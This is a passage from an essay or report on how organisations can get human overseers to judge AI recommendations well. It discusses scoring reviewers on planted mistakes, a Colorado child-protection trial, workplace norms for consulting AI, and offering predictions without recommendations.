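A live version could bring status concerns back. A junior doctor who knows that her head of department gave the first answer may not want to contradict him, so the hospital should hide his name and his answer from her. It could also mix in some undisputed cases, so that she can't assume somebody is wrong. Letting the first person reconsider would be risky if others could see it. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models committee voting in which observers can see whether members changed position after the discussion. Because of this, low-ability members vote for their original view even when they think it is wrong. The people in Berger and colleagues' data had no such audience. They also didn't know that someone else might settle the case, and knowing this could make a real first reader less careful.

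### Scoring people on cases with known answers

An employer can test whether overseers are checking the AI's recommendations by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. Some would be old cases with a confirmed outcome and the AI's real recommendation. In others, the employer would plant a wrong recommendation. It would reward overseers for getting these cases right and ignore how often they agree with the AI. This targets careless approval and removes the reason to override for show or to meet a quota. Two reviewers who each see 20 sound recommendations and 20 planted mistakes could score as follows.

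| | Sound recommendations accepted | Planted mistakes accepted | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 40% | 32 of 40 |
| Second reviewer | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 40% | 20 of 40 |

Their override rates are identical, but the second reviewer can't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

The same data can help to show why a reviewer does badly. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. The ability to distinguish good advice from bad is

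d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first reviewer has a d′ of 1.8 and the second has a d′ of 0. A person who overrides to impress a manager should accept less advice of both kinds, with little change in d′. Somebody who lacks skill or isn't reading the cases will have a low d′ however often she agrees. An employer might respond to the first problem by hiding her record and to the second with training or a lighter workload.

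Planted mistakes also provide evidence faster than real ones, which may be too rare to judge a reviewer by. Out of 40 planted mistakes, a reviewer who catches 60% on average has about a 98% chance of catching at least 18, while one who catches 30% has about a 3% chance. If the employer planted one mistake in every 50 cases, a reviewer would need to review 2,000 cases to encounter 40.

None of the experiments on status concern and AI advice has tested this kind of scoring. But managers should probably see only the score, not the reliance figures, because evaluators in *Barriers to AI Adoption* marked people down for relying on AI even when only accuracy was supposed to matter.

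Planting mistakes also creates risks. The software has to reveal each one before it affects a patient or an applicant. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the employer adds mistakes to another 5%, reviewers will see twice as many mistakes as the AI makes and may start rejecting sound advice. Telling them the AI's real error rate might help. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the AI's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. Scoring reviewers only on planted mistakes would reward them for rejecting everything, so the score also has to count how they handle sound recommendations. Because a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, the score should weight the two errors differently, which deals with the problem Fox and Van Weelden describe.

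### Encouraging people to consult the AI

Managers can also try to change how observers interpret the use of an AI. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child protection service in Colorado where this may have worked (*Better Together?*). Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, a team could also look up an algorithm's score for each child, from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the service would remove the child from home within two years. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but didn't require it.

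The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. Hospital visits for injuries were 29% (six percentage points) lower among children whose scores were available, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change. The teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often, so they weren't simply following the score. In their meeting notes, they paid more attention to new details in the latest report, which the algorithm didn't use.

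The service encouraged people to look at the score, but not necessarily to agree with it. Before the trial, it trained workers with examples in which the score should not decide the matter. For example, a child with no history might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Workers therefore had an obvious and respectable reason to depart from the score, so departing from it was probably a poor way to show off. Each team also had to reach a unanimous decision, and a supervisor usually looked up the score, so individuals had no reliance rate of their own to worry about.

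Almog suggests that the managers' encouragement reduced the stigma of using the tool. That is plausible, but Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, not the encouragement. The same managers and training were in place for both groups of children, so the trial can't show how much the managers or the training contributed.

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, varied both the norm and who set it. People in the United Kingdom imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. They read that either their boss or their colleagues usually consulted one of two sources, an AI tool or a senior analyst. They then read which source they had chosen themselves, and that the client was unhappy with the result. Participants regretted the choice more if it went against the norm. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst,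 partly because they blamed the AI less than they would have blamed the analyst. This difference in regret was smaller when AI was the norm.

Kornowicz and colleagues found no significant difference in regret between norms set by the boss and norms set by colleagues. They planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so a smaller difference could exist, and the result doesn't establish that it doesn't matter which an organisation starts with. Participants also rated how they would feel after a failure rather than making decisions, so the study didn't measure how much weight they would give an AI's recommendation. The paper cites stronger evidence on adoption from Alexander and colleagues, who found that seeing others use an algorithm increased its use more than learning how accurate it was.

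That finding also shows the risk. People who adopt a tool because everyone else has may keep following it when it is wrong, and if managers reward reliance, some employees will rely on it for show. A norm of consulting the AI and then explaining the decision, whether or not it matches the AI's recommendation, seems safer than a norm of using the AI as much as possible.

### Giving a prediction without a recommendation

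The Colorado score came with no recommended action, which may also have mattered. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed bail decisions even though judges could already learn the defendant's risk level. An organisation that worries about overseers following an AI to avoid blame can give them the prediction without a recommendation. Overseers then have no official answer to follow for that reason, or to override to impress others. Almog also mentions a model in which a recommendation becomes the reference point for the decision-maker's own choice, and leaving it out would remove that reference point.

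A rule that requires action above some score may add little if people know things the algorithm doesn't. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above some score would probably not have helped, because the child protection teams could identify high-scoring children who later came to little harm.

Organisations can also provide recommendations for only some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, set out a way to choose those cases based on what the same person would decide with and without a recommendation. A loan officer, for example, might approve nearly all established firms anyway and ignore the algorithm when she knows the applicant. Recommendations would then affect her decisions only on the remaining applicants, and would help only where the algorithm's choice is better than the one she would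 have made alone. If fear of blame leads her to accept every recommendation to refuse these applicants a loan, the lender could stop sending recommendations for the kinds of applicant she judges well on her own. To find out which kinds those are, the lender would have to withhold some recommendations at random and see what she decides.

One drawback of predictions is that people misread them. In Colorado, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Workers knew that risk didn't rise evenly with the score, and the screen displayed the percentages, but they seem to have used only the 1-to-20 score in their discussions. Someone who goes by the score alone could think a 20 is a third riskier than a 15, when the risk is more than three times as high. People who discount advice will probably also discount predictions, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study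 did.

An extreme prediction can also work like a recommendation. A social worker who decides against investigating a child with a score of 20 will struggle to explain that decision if the child is later hurt, whether or not the screen displayed a recommendation to investigate. So removing the recommendation probably reduces the pressure most for mid-range scores. No experiment seems to have given overseers the same AI's predictions with and without a recommendation while also varying who was watching.

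### Comparing the options

| Option | Distortion it reduces | Distortion it may worsen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide reliance from whoever decides pay, and keep a log for auditors | Overriding to look skilled | Careless approval | Tested on overseers in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, though without an audit |
| Release overrides only after the outcome is known | Choosing whichever answer looks most able | Favouring the likeliest answer when a rarer mistake is much worse | Inferred from the models of Prat and Fox and Van Weelden |
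| Show the AI's output only to the overseer | Overriding to look skilled | Careless approval | Inferred from Weitzner's model |
| Fix pay in advance | Overriding for the sake of a career | Lack of effort | Inferred from Weitzner's model |
| Collect independent answers, with a second person to settle disagreements | Defending a first answer, and following the AI for cover | Failing to catch the AI's mistakes | Simulated by Berger and colleagues from past answers, with no live trial |
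| Score decisions on known cases, including planted mistakes | Careless approval, and overriding for show | Rejecting sound advice, if planted mistakes are too common | Inferred |
| Encourage people to consult the AI | Avoiding AI out of embarrassment | Over-deference | Inferred: Grimon and Mills did not vary the encouragement, and Kornowicz and colleagues measured imagined regret |
| Give a prediction without a recommendation | Following the AI for cover, and overriding for show | Ordinary discounting, and misreading the prediction | Partly tested: a score alone helped Grimon and Mills' teams, but they did not compare it with a recommendation |
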